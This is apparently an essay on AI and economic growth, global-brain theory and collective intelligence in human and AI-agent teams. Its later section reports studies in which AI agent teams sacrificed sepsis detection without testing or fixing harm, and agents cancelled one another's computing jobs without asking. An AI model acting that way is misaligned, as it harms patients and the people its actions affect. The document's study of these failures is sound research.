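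William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, devised six tests for whether a singularity is approaching. According to the abstract of his 2015 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the key question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour and materials. If it replaces them easily, ever-cheaper computing can drive ever-faster growth. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one test is whether productivity growth is speeding up, and another is whether the share of income going to owners of capital is approaching 100 percent. Productivity growth was slowing when he looked, and he concluded that the singularity would not come before 2100. These tests can detect an acceleration that has begun, but they would have little time to detect a sudden one.

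### Weak links

Economists expect a slow response mainly because tasks depend on one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) built on Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that are hard to improve take up a growing share of the economy as others get cheaper. They concluded that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". However, their model allows growth to explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

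Jones calls the essential, slow tasks weak links. In the abstract of Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, his example is that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what such tasks do to total output. Let s be the share of output that AI takes over with unlimited productivity. Let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks instead of between labour and computing power. If σ is below 1, output multiplies by:

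(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

About two-thirds of output goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work that a person could do remotely on a computer. The share of output that pays for such work, s, is then one-third, and 1/(1 − s) is 1.5. With σ = 0.3, their preferred value, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is about 0.43, and 1.5 raised to that power is about 1.19. Unlimited free work of this kind would therefore give the economy a one-time gain of about 19 percent. Unlimited free software alone would add less than 1 percent, because software is only about 2 percent of output.

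| Share of output that AI does without limit | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| One-third | 19 percent | 50 percent | 3.4-fold |
| 95 percent | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

The result depends heavily on σ, and at σ = 1 even one unlimited task would make output infinite. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same, but office workers who lost their jobs would look for other work. If the released third of the economy's inputs were just as productive in the remaining tasks, the gain would be closer to 80 percent than 19. That is probably too high, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, but it would still be a one-off gain.

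The same formula explains much of the disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who in effect assume σ = 1 when they combine thinking with physical research. If σ were 0.3 in research too, unlimited thinking would raise research effort by only about 70 percent until people built more laboratories. A century of progress in a decade would then have to wait for robots. The right value of σ is as uncertain here as it is for AI research.

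Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as automation spreads to more tasks. If machines keep improving as they have across US business, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, growth is about 6 percent in 2030 and almost 10 percent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower case, whether AI can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for 75 years, so we cannot tell from today's growth figures whether it can.

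Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on estimates of which tasks machines had taken over, which they got by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". Halving the tool's estimate of the pace of automation cuts the measured advantage of machines over people from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Their faster case also starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the long-run rate, so it does not describe the economy before AI.

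Critics mostly accept that weak links limit growth but expect them to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies to a version of the argument in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. It predicts at least 30 percent by then because it expects automation to come earlier. The two sides disagree more about timing than about economics, and both expect very fast growth if machines take over every essential task.

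### How quickly people put AI to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known version of the slow view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. They expect adoption to take decades however quickly the methods improve. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they also argue that many tasks, such as forecasting elections, have an "irreducible error" that no amount of intelligence removes, and that trained people are already close to it.

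Slow adoption would delay the gains from AI, while irreducible error would make some of them impossible. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assumes in its scenarios that full automation would eventually multiply world output by a hundred, which means growth of 26 percent a year if the increase takes 20 years but less than 5 percent if it takes a century. The authors call slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but they think it is unlikely to prevent such growth because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

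Smith thinks the argument over an explosion matters less than people suppose. If AI keeps improving at its present steady pace, he expects it to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and robots will probably follow. He also doubts that smooth progress in AI will produce smooth economic growth. In a November post on Noahpinion, he cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines in which a technology did little for productivity until it became useful enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rose quickly in that part of the economy, and the burst soon ended. Steady progress could therefore set off "a whole bunch of little local Singularities".

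This is a good reason not to treat a year of modest growth as a forecast. But for the reason Jones gives, a burst of growth in one industry raises total output only by a limited amount while other industries stay slow. In Smith's account, the whole economy would be transformed if many industries crossed their thresholds within a few years of one another. AI may make that more likely than electricity did, because one model can be used in many trades. In July, though, Smith wrote that superhuman AI had in effect arrived and that people were still driving to work, sitting at computers and collecting pay much as before.

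### Output, electricity and chips in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. Consumer spending and AI-driven business investment both contributed to the upward revision. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive.

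Output per hour worked is a better measure of whether it does. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in November that this had grown 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years, so Nordhaus's first test still shows no sign of a break. His test of capital's share gives a slightly different result. International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. That fits what Nordhaus would expect, but Jones and Tonetti's figures show that capital's share of private business income had already risen from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, mostly before companies used language models much.

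Physical supply constraints are already slowing the construction of data centres. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and in November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. Its *World Energy Outlook* attributes the limits on growth to delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects some will never go ahead.

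The projection implies that electricity use grows by about 16 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it nearly 400-fold in five years. AI's share of data centres' electricity can rise, and chips will do more work per unit of power, but those two changes seem unlikely to close so large a gap. Either power supply will grow much faster than the agency expects, or the growth in computing will slow well before 2030. If computing growth slows, AI companies would depend more on better software.

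## How a global brain is supposed to form and work

Shortages of chips, power and experiments hold back machines that improve themselves. Theorists of the global brain expect greater intelligence to come from the links between people, computers and documents, so their forecast doesn't depend on any one machine becoming much more intelligent. Heylighen has developed the fullest version of this theory. He works in cybernetics, the study of how complex systems communicate and control themselves.

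### Older ideas of a world mind

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen sorts his predecessors into three groups. One group, the organicists, regards society as a living thing. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer observed in the late nineteenth century that societies, like animals, grow, become more complex and develop parts that depend on one another. He thought the comparison failed for the mind, because an animal's consciousness sits in one small part of its body while a society's is spread among all its members. Later the futurologist Joël de Rosnay traced flows of matter, energy and information through the "global organism", and the biologist Gregory Stock compared the growth of railways and telephone networks to that of arteries and nerves. Heylighen complains that organicists neglect conflict and so tend to defend things as they are. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa used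 the comparison this way when he told rebellious plebeians that the hands should not rebel against the rest of the body.

Encyclopedists wanted to collect the world's knowledge in one place. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopedia that a large staff would keep current and anyone could consult. He expected the shared understanding it created to lead to peace. Heylighen considers Wikipedia close to this ideal but far from a brain, because it stores knowledge but does not act on it.

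Emergentists expected a higher consciousness to emerge. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, believed that consciousness grows with complexity and that the world's network of thought, which he called the noosphere, would become a kind of super-consciousness. Peter Russell, who gave the global brain its name, recommended meditation as a way towards this higher consciousness. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress based his argument on the similarity between the number of neurons in a brain, which he put at ten billion, and the almost ten billion people who will soon live on Earth. Heylighen answers that the usual estimate is now 100 billion neurons, and that none of these writers explained how or why a new level would emerge.

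The computer scientist Valentin Turchin came closer to an explanation in 1977 with the idea of a metasystem transition, in which separate systems come under a new level of control and start to work as one larger system. Turchin applied it to the nervous system. In the simplest animals, each sensor connects directly to a muscle. Some animals have interconnected pathways that follow a fixed program, others have connections that change with experience, and a few can think. Heylighen joined Turchin's research project in 1990 and proposed how natural selection could produce such steps. He believed that the Internet had fixed connections but would soon be able to learn, and then to think.

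### Society as a self-maintaining system

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) defines a living system, without reference to genes, as a network of processes that makes its own components. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell makes the molecules it consists of, and people, with the help of tools, make more people and more tools. Every country imports goods, people and knowledge, so Heylighen applies the definition only to world society as a whole.

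Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the concept of autopoiesis, reserved it for organisms and required a living thing to make its own boundary. Heylighen replies that the atmosphere and the Earth's crust already protect world society, and that a hermit crab is no less alive for borrowing its shell.

An organism needs a metabolism to process matter and energy, and a nervous system to process information. Society's metabolism includes mines and farms that take materials in, roads and pipelines that distribute them, and sewers and chimneys that get rid of the waste. For the nervous system, Heylighen adapted a list of functions from the systems theorist James Grier Miller and judged how far the Internet had taken over each.

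| Function | In an animal | In society | On the Internet, as Heylighen saw it in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sense organs | Reporters, researchers | Marginal |
| Interpreting | Perception | Experts, politicians, public opinion | Marginal |
| Carrying signals | Nerves | Communication media | Well supported |
| Remembering | Neural memory | Libraries, schools | Well supported |
| Associating | Changes in synapses | Scientific discovery, social learning | Still to come |
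| Deciding | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters | Early examples only |
| Acting | Nerves that move muscles | Executives | Marginal |

His main example of control without a controller is the market. If frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, growers elsewhere produce more, and the price falls back. This is a negative feedback loop, in which a deviation sets off actions that reduce it. Good control also needs amplification, where a small error brings a large response. In a market, a small rise in price can bring a great deal of investment. The loop's goal is to satisfy demand, which comes from all consumers together. Soviet planners had no such feedback and could not work out how many shoes people needed.

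Heylighen admits that markets also produce speculative bubbles and fail to account for pollution, and he wants governments to constrain markets from outside. His global brain has no single controller, but it has some central parts.

### How a network could learn

Much of the coordination Heylighen describes happens through stigmergy, in which people leave marks in a shared medium and those marks prompt further action. Someone writes a poor Wikipedia article, a reader corrects a mistake, and the correction prompts a third person to add a source, all without anyone assigning the work. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) gives Wikipedia and the Google search engine as working examples. Free riders do little harm to such a system because knowledge isn't used up when people share it.

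Problems can travel through a network too. When a system administrator on USENET could not fix a fault, other members might each solve part of it or point to someone who could. David Weinbaum's working paper *A Framework for Scalable Cognition* (2012) calls this kind of process the "propagation of challenges". No participant has to understand the whole problem, but each needs some idea of who might deal with the rest. If people guess badly, the problem keeps circulating without being solved.

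The network needs good links, and Heylighen borrowed a rule for making them from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb's rule is that neurons that fire in quick succession become more strongly connected. On the web, a link from page A to page B would grow stronger whenever somebody read B soon after A, and it would weaken if few people did. If many readers went from A to B to C, the system would add a direct link from A to C.

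In the 1990s Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen built small experimental webs on this principle. Each page stood for a common English noun, and the links began at random. Volunteers moved from word to word by choosing the linked word that seemed most closely related, and the program strengthened the links they used. Related words gradually became directly linked. The researchers could then activate several words at once and let the activation spread along the links in proportion to their strength. Heylighen reports that activating "building", "work" and "paper" together brought up "office".

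The experiments showed that a simple rule can combine many people's judgements into one usable map without an editor. But the volunteers were choosing related words on purpose. People on the web also click a link because it is at the top of the page or because its headline annoys them, and the rule would strengthen those links too. The volunteers already had the association with "office", so the network had only collected common knowledge.

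A brain also has to judge which information to trust. Heylighen thought Google's PageRank method already did part of this. It treats a page as authoritative if other authoritative pages link to it, and resolves the circularity by repeating the calculation until the scores settle. He hoped to combine PageRank with learned links, so that someone who described a problem loosely would still find a reliable solution.

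### Why integration should grow, and how fast

Heylighen's argument for integration begins with the division of labour. A person who lives near fruit trees may do better by trading fruit for meat than by hunting, and gets better at growing fruit as requests come in. Specialists depend on one another, so they need trust and enforceable contracts. Technology then reduces what he calls friction, the loss of time, energy and information when things move. Once a hospital can easily find and supervise a cleaning firm, it no longer needs to employ its own cleaners. The firm can serve many hospitals, and they all come to depend more on the network.

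Cooperation must also survive people who take the benefits without contributing. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that shared culture restrains such people, because majorities press minorities to conform and cheats are usually in the minority. Groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the others, and better communication makes the groups larger. This mechanism weakens as fewer groups remain to compete. It could explain how villages became nations, but it is less able to explain the last step to a single world society.

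Lower friction helps producers respond to shortages, but it also leaves less to stop diseases, computer viruses and stock-market panics from spreading. A poor harvest in one country can cause job losses in another. Heylighen expects these troubles to force society to build better monitoring and global institutions. He compares this with evolution, in which blood vessels let microbes travel faster and animals then evolved white blood cells to catch them.

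That comparison leaves out the animals that died of infection first. Evolution could continue despite many failures because there were many animals, but there is only one world society. Heylighen does add a large condition, that society must avoid catastrophe in the short term.

He gave three reasons to doubt that the world would split into rival blocs. Countries that cut themselves off lose trade and technology and fall behind. Fast communication makes everybody converge on one standard, because people choose whatever they meet most often. He also believed that people everywhere share basic values such as health, friendship, freedom and safety.

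In 2007 Heylighen expected most of the developments he described to take 10 to 20 years, and the superorganism to be plain to everybody "by the next half century". This is far slower than Vinge's month or two. Heylighen thought only something like a nuclear war or an asteroid could stop this process.

### People and AI in one network

In 2026, Heylighen still preferred the network because he doubted that an isolated machine could improve itself very far, and he included language models in it. Learning about societies and markets takes experience, hunches and experiments, and he thinks groups of people do this best with help from AI, robots, satellites and measuring instruments. People would supply purposes and contact with the world, and AI would supply its much wider knowledge. They would cooperate better the more closely their values matched.

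In 2007 Heylighen wrote that the network could acquire creative intelligence without sophisticated AI programs, simply by organising its own information better. He now sees AI as an indispensable partner. His new argument makes a good case that AI needs contact with the world, but a weaker one that it needs people for this. Robots and satellites could provide much of the data by themselves, and the better they become, the less people would have to add. The remaining argument for needing people is Heylighen's claim that language models have no goals except those their users give them. Somebody would still have to set the goals, but that is a much smaller role than the partnership he describes.

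### Planetary intelligence and megasystems

In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) drew on astrobiology to ask whether thinking can operate on the scale of a whole planet. According to the University of Rochester, they called this a thought experiment. In their scheme, a planet can pass from a young biosphere to a mature one that helps keep it habitable, then from an immature technological system to a mature one that does the same. They place the Earth at the immature technological stage because industry changes the climate without regulating it.

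Their idea, unlike Heylighen's, comes with a demanding test. An intelligent planet should be able to control its own condition, so an observer could look for results in the air and oceans instead of counting links. By this test, the 1987 treaty that led countries to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals would be a small success, while rising carbon dioxide is a large failure.

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, starts from AI companies. She finished the paper in January 2025, and the journal *Disputatio* published it a year later in an issue dated 2024. Her argument runs as follows:

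1. AI keeps improving until there are "hyperintelligent" systems. These include "savants", which far exceed people at some tasks and fail oddly at others, as well as systems that are better at everything.
2. At least one such system spans the globe, adapts as a whole, and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in it by exchanging information with it in both directions, through phones as well as brain implants.
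4. People who are connected in this way are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks that the first and third premises are already true and that the second will be within five to ten years. Companies have good reason to connect their services, since customers want a phone that works with their car. She calls the result a megasystem. Services from competing companies may also combine into hybrid megasystems that nobody designed. Each company can test its own chatbot, but no company or government has the authority to control the combination. Schneider compares testing a single chatbot to studying one bird to explain a flock. Outsiders may be unable to tell where such a system begins and ends, because one app can belong to several networks at once, some of which may be secret.

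Her definition of a global brain is very broad. It covers both systems that set their own goals and "leashed in" systems that an organisation controls, so one company's bundle of search, email and AI comes close to qualifying. By that definition, saying that phone users are part of a global brain adds little to saying that they use the company's products. Her claim about hybrid megasystems adds more, because it predicts behaviour that no company intended. But her evidence for it is thin, consisting mainly of surprising behaviour by single chatbots and an OpenAI simulation in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek learned to stockpile objects.

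### What the theory predicts

Heylighen concedes that weaker theories could also explain the broad trends, such as growing trade and flatter organisations. His case for the organism model depends on specific predictions about its organs. He thinks one failed prediction would not refute the model, but several would be a reason to abandon it. His 20-year forecast period ends in 2027, so it is fair to check the predictions now.

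He expected automated tunnels to carry goods from warehouses to the basements of city homes, like a circulatory system, and noted that the Dutch were testing prototypes. No large city has built such a network, and vans still make the deliveries. He also expected computers to acquire an immune system. Security software now looks for unfamiliar behaviour as well as known viruses, though engineers had sufficient reason to build it without the biological analogy. He expected global agreement on values and standards, and named the European Union as the most successful integration so far. Since then, several countries have adopted the euro and Britain has left the Union.

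His best prediction was that the web would learn associations from its users. People still place most hyperlinks by hand, but online shops and video sites now learn from the order in which people view items. But a simpler theory predicts this equally well. Companies earn more if they recommend what Internet users want, so they build systems that learn what that is.

In an article dated March 2007, Heylighen suggested that low friction might explain the stable growth of the preceding years, but he also warned that it makes booms and busts worse. The worldwide financial crisis of 2008 therefore doesn't refute him, but his model can't predict either stability or crisis unless it also specifies which kind of feedback is stronger.

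### Whether the comparison with a brain helps

Heylighen says that whether it is useful to model society as an organism matters more than whether it strictly is one. The comparison has been useful for design, since he and Bollen took their learning rule from neurons. But Google's founders reached a similar method of ranking pages without it, by thinking about how scientists cite one another.

The best defense of Heylighen's view is probably the language model. It combines the writing of a great many people in a network of weighted connections, and it answers loosely worded questions by association, much as he had hoped the web would. He was right that people would stop needing exact keywords. But a company trains that network at intervals, and as Heylighen notes, its weights do not change while people use it. A private chat also leaves no public trace, so the next person with the same problem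 cannot find the answer there as they could on a public forum. If the company later trains on the chat, the company holds whatever the model learns from it.

### Platforms with owners

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen writes that no individual, organisation or machine controls the system. He also argued in 2007 that growing dependence makes it harder for any organisation to dominate the others, although he expected global monopolies in markets where size is an advantage. Schneider estimates that Google handles about 92 percent of search activity, and its parent company runs email, maps, documents and translation under common goals.

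A defender of the theory has several answers that work against the idea that one firm runs the whole network. Google does not decide what people write or what they search for. A decentralised system can have hubs, as Schneider herself points out. No company controls what happens when its services interact with those of its rivals.

Networks can learn by different rules. In Bollen and Heylighen's experiments, links grew stronger when people found words related. According to Schneider, platforms such as TikTok and Facebook show people as much emotionally charged material as possible because it keeps them there longer. These platforms also learn from their users without anyone directing each recommendation, but the companies have chosen what counts as success.

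This is a problem within Heylighen's own theory, because a cybernetic system acts to bring the world closer to its goal. In his account of the market, all consumers together set the goal. On a commercial platform, the owner sets much of it and therefore has control in the cybernetic sense. Users can leave, which limits how far the owner's goal can depart from theirs, but leaving is hard when their friends and colleagues stay. The theory fits Wikipedia, where volunteers set most of the rules, much better than it fits TikTok.

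## What happens when many people and machines think together

Heylighen's theory assumes that people and machines become more intelligent as a whole as they become more connected. Nobody can test this on a global scale, but researchers have tested small versions of it with groups of up to six people, people working with AI, and teams of up to about fifty AI agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps).

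### Groups of people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, looked for a similar factor by giving 699 people, in groups of two to five, a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one task usually did well on the rest. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a single factor called c accounted for 43 to 44 percent of the variation in the groups' scores, and its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns at talking. The factor doesn't seem to depend on meeting in person, since *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading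 between the Lines?* also found it in groups that communicated only by text.

Researchers disagree about how solid c is. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, by Riedl, Kim, Woolley and colleagues (2021), pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for it. But *g versus c*, a critical review of 19 samples, found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) traces group performance to the members' own ability. According to *High-performing teams*, the members' average IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups in Bates and Gupta's experiments.

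The dispute matters less for a global mind than one might expect, because c compares groups with other groups. A group could score high on c and still do worse than its cleverest member would alone. Woolley holds that the way a group works together matters a great deal, while Bates and Gupta attribute most of the gain to recruiting clever people. We can infer little from either result about what happens when a group of five becomes a network of millions.

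### People working with AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs fell furthest short on decision tasks and did relatively well at creating content. They tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

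A person and an AI working together can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a person checks its answers. The person corrects four of the ten mistakes but also overrules eight of the 90 correct answers, so the pair gets 86 right. The pair can beat the AI even if the person is less accurate than the AI overall, as long as the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

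The pooled experiments ended in 2023, and models have improved a lot since. If the pattern holds, stronger models will increase the number of decisions where the person makes the result worse. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Neither this experiment nor METR's trials with programmers tested AI working alone, so they don't show how much the person contributed. In AI research the person probably still contributes a lot, since agents have done poorly there without human help.

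### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In 1907 Francis Galton published an analysis of guesses by visitors to a livestock fair about the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but the median was within 0.8 percent of the true weight. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancelled.

Voting works in a similar way. Suppose that each of N agents answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

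P = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of N. With five agents at p = 0.7, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9 percent, four 36.0 percent and five 16.8 percent. The majority is therefore right 83.7 percent of the time.

Now suppose that the agents are copies of one model and tend to get the same questions wrong. Each copy is right 90 percent of the time on three-quarters of the questions, and only 10 percent of the time on the other quarter. Each copy still averages 70 percent, but a majority vote on the hard questions almost always picks the wrong answer.

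| Agents | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spots | Effective number of agents with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 percent | 70.0 percent | 1 |
| 3 | 78.4 percent | 73.6 percent | 1.4 |
| 5 | 83.7 percent | 74.6 percent | 1.5 |
| 11 | 92.2 percent | 75.0 percent | 1.6 |
| 25 | 98.3 percent | 75.0 percent | 1.7 |

The last column uses a formula from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between two agents' errors, N agents reduce random scatter as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents would. Here ρ is 0.57, so the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.75. Voting can also lower accuracy. If copies are right 95 percent of the time on 60 percent of the questions and 32.5 percent of the time on the rest, each averages 70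 percent, but a large enough team that votes gets only 60 percent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 agents built from 13 fairly small models. On grade-school mathematics, a single agent was right 34.3 percent of the time. At least one of 30 agents had the right answer in 54.4 percent of cases, but voting closed almost none of that gap. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own raised accuracy by 26.5 points with one partner and 26.6 points with 29. Much of that gain probably came from a second chance to think, because the models had to answer before explaining. On estimation problems like Galton's, biases that all copies shared made up about 87 percent of the squared error, and averaging a team's answers reduced the typical error by only about 6 percent.

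Mixing models helps in some cases. A team of five different models beat each of its members at estimation, but mixed teams did no better than their strongest member on the mathematics and knowledge questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna found earlier, in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), that a small pilot can indicate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, without the need to build the large team.

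People also lose independence when they all ask the same model. If 25 people are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 98.3 percent of the time. If they all follow a model that is right 90 percent of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90 percent because they all make the same errors. There is some evidence that using a model reduces variety in creative work. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were more like one another than the stories people wrote unaided.

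If much of humanity consults the same few models, the global network might contain fewer independent opinions than before, even as each person gets better answers. This loss is more dangerous for forecasts and value judgements than for questions that people can check against the world, where one dissenter with a good test can correct everyone.

### When adding agents helps

Human organisations also gain from dividing up work, and this benefit does not depend on people making independent errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving each the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends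 on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

The losses occur because a team with a fixed budget must use part of it for messages, leaving less for the work, and because those messages compress what each member has seen. A single agent can look back over its whole history at every step. Teams whose members worked separately and simply combined their results amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold where a coordinator checked the results first. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of a task set. Better models may therefore need teams less on today's tasks, although people will then give them harder ones. These are tendencies, since the study's statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance.

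The burden of communication rises quickly with team size. If everyone talks to everyone, n members have n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 28 for eight members, 120 for sixteen and almost 50 million for ten thousand. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams' token use grew with the square of their size, while performance rose and then fell. On abstract algebra and formal logic, one model's accuracy fell by 27 percent when the team grew from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents.

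Discussion can also make a group worse by spreading mistakes. In a model in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), each round of discussion persuades some wrong agents to switch to the right answer and some right agents to switch to the wrong one. If 30 percent of the wrong agents and 10 percent of the right ones switch in each round, accuracy settles at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. Discussion would therefore improve a team that starts at 60 percent accuracy but worsen one that starts at 80 percent.

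Many reported gains from teamwork come from the extra computing that teams use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 comparisons from nine published studies in which a team beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and vote. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 percent, and a plain vote among five separate answers, which took less computing than the debate, 74.7 percent. PACE also gives a theoretical reason, which is that talk can add information only when agents start with different information, though it may help them use what they already have.

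### Who looks after the whole

A manager reduces the number of links between agents. Nine agents who all talk to each other have 36 links, but eight workers who each talk only to one manager have eight. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared such a team, made up of copies of one Claude model, with a single agent running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to choose which one to give up.

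Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. The program's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower with teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, than with a single agent. The gap was 35 to 36 points for two other recent models and 1 to 5 points for two weaker ones. But the gap did not always grow with capability. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

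Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each wait for someone else to help. Each agent wrote its own module, and often none ran the finished program on real data. When an agent did notice harm, it was less likely than a single agent to fix it. Testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though these behaviours explained the news results less well. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

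*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different person to serve, which is closer to how a worldwide network would work. In one of its four settings, up to sixteen researchers' agents shared a nightly computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible result when they could send messages and 7 percent when they could not, while a single agent serving everybody achieved 64 percent. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents using some other models instead repeatedly cancelled or shrank one another's jobs without asking.

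The gap between teams and a single coordinator can depend on how the team is set up. In a simulated clinic where agents tried to get urgent patients seen on the same day, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for a single coordinator. In the same clinic, Opus 5 agents that shared only the patients' notes and the calendar did better than agents that could also message one another. This fits Heylighen's idea that people can coordinate through marks in a shared medium, at least when the medium is well designed.

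Agents can also fail together by all making the same sensible choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation in which nine agents each had one job left, and two servers had room for six jobs and two jobs. When all the agents learned that the larger server had come back after a failure, every agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it. Six jobs finished, three failed, and the smaller server stood idle. Any one of the agents could have been certain of success by choosing the smaller server. All the agents had correct information, but identical agents had no reason to act differently. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, spread the requests out and got more jobs done than giving them all the same number.

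### The idea of a social intelligence explosion

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers affiliated with Google, argues that the usual picture of the singularity as one enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as larger primate groups, then language, then writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian clerk could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and want builders to put as much effort into the agents' institutions as into the agents themselves.

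Their main experimental evidence comes from single models. Reasoning models trained only to get answers right start to write out arguments between different points of view, and encouraging this improved the models' accuracy on hard problems. That supports the view that disagreement helps reasoning. It also weakens the case for a society of separate agents, since one model can apparently produce the whole debate without sending messages or compressing history.

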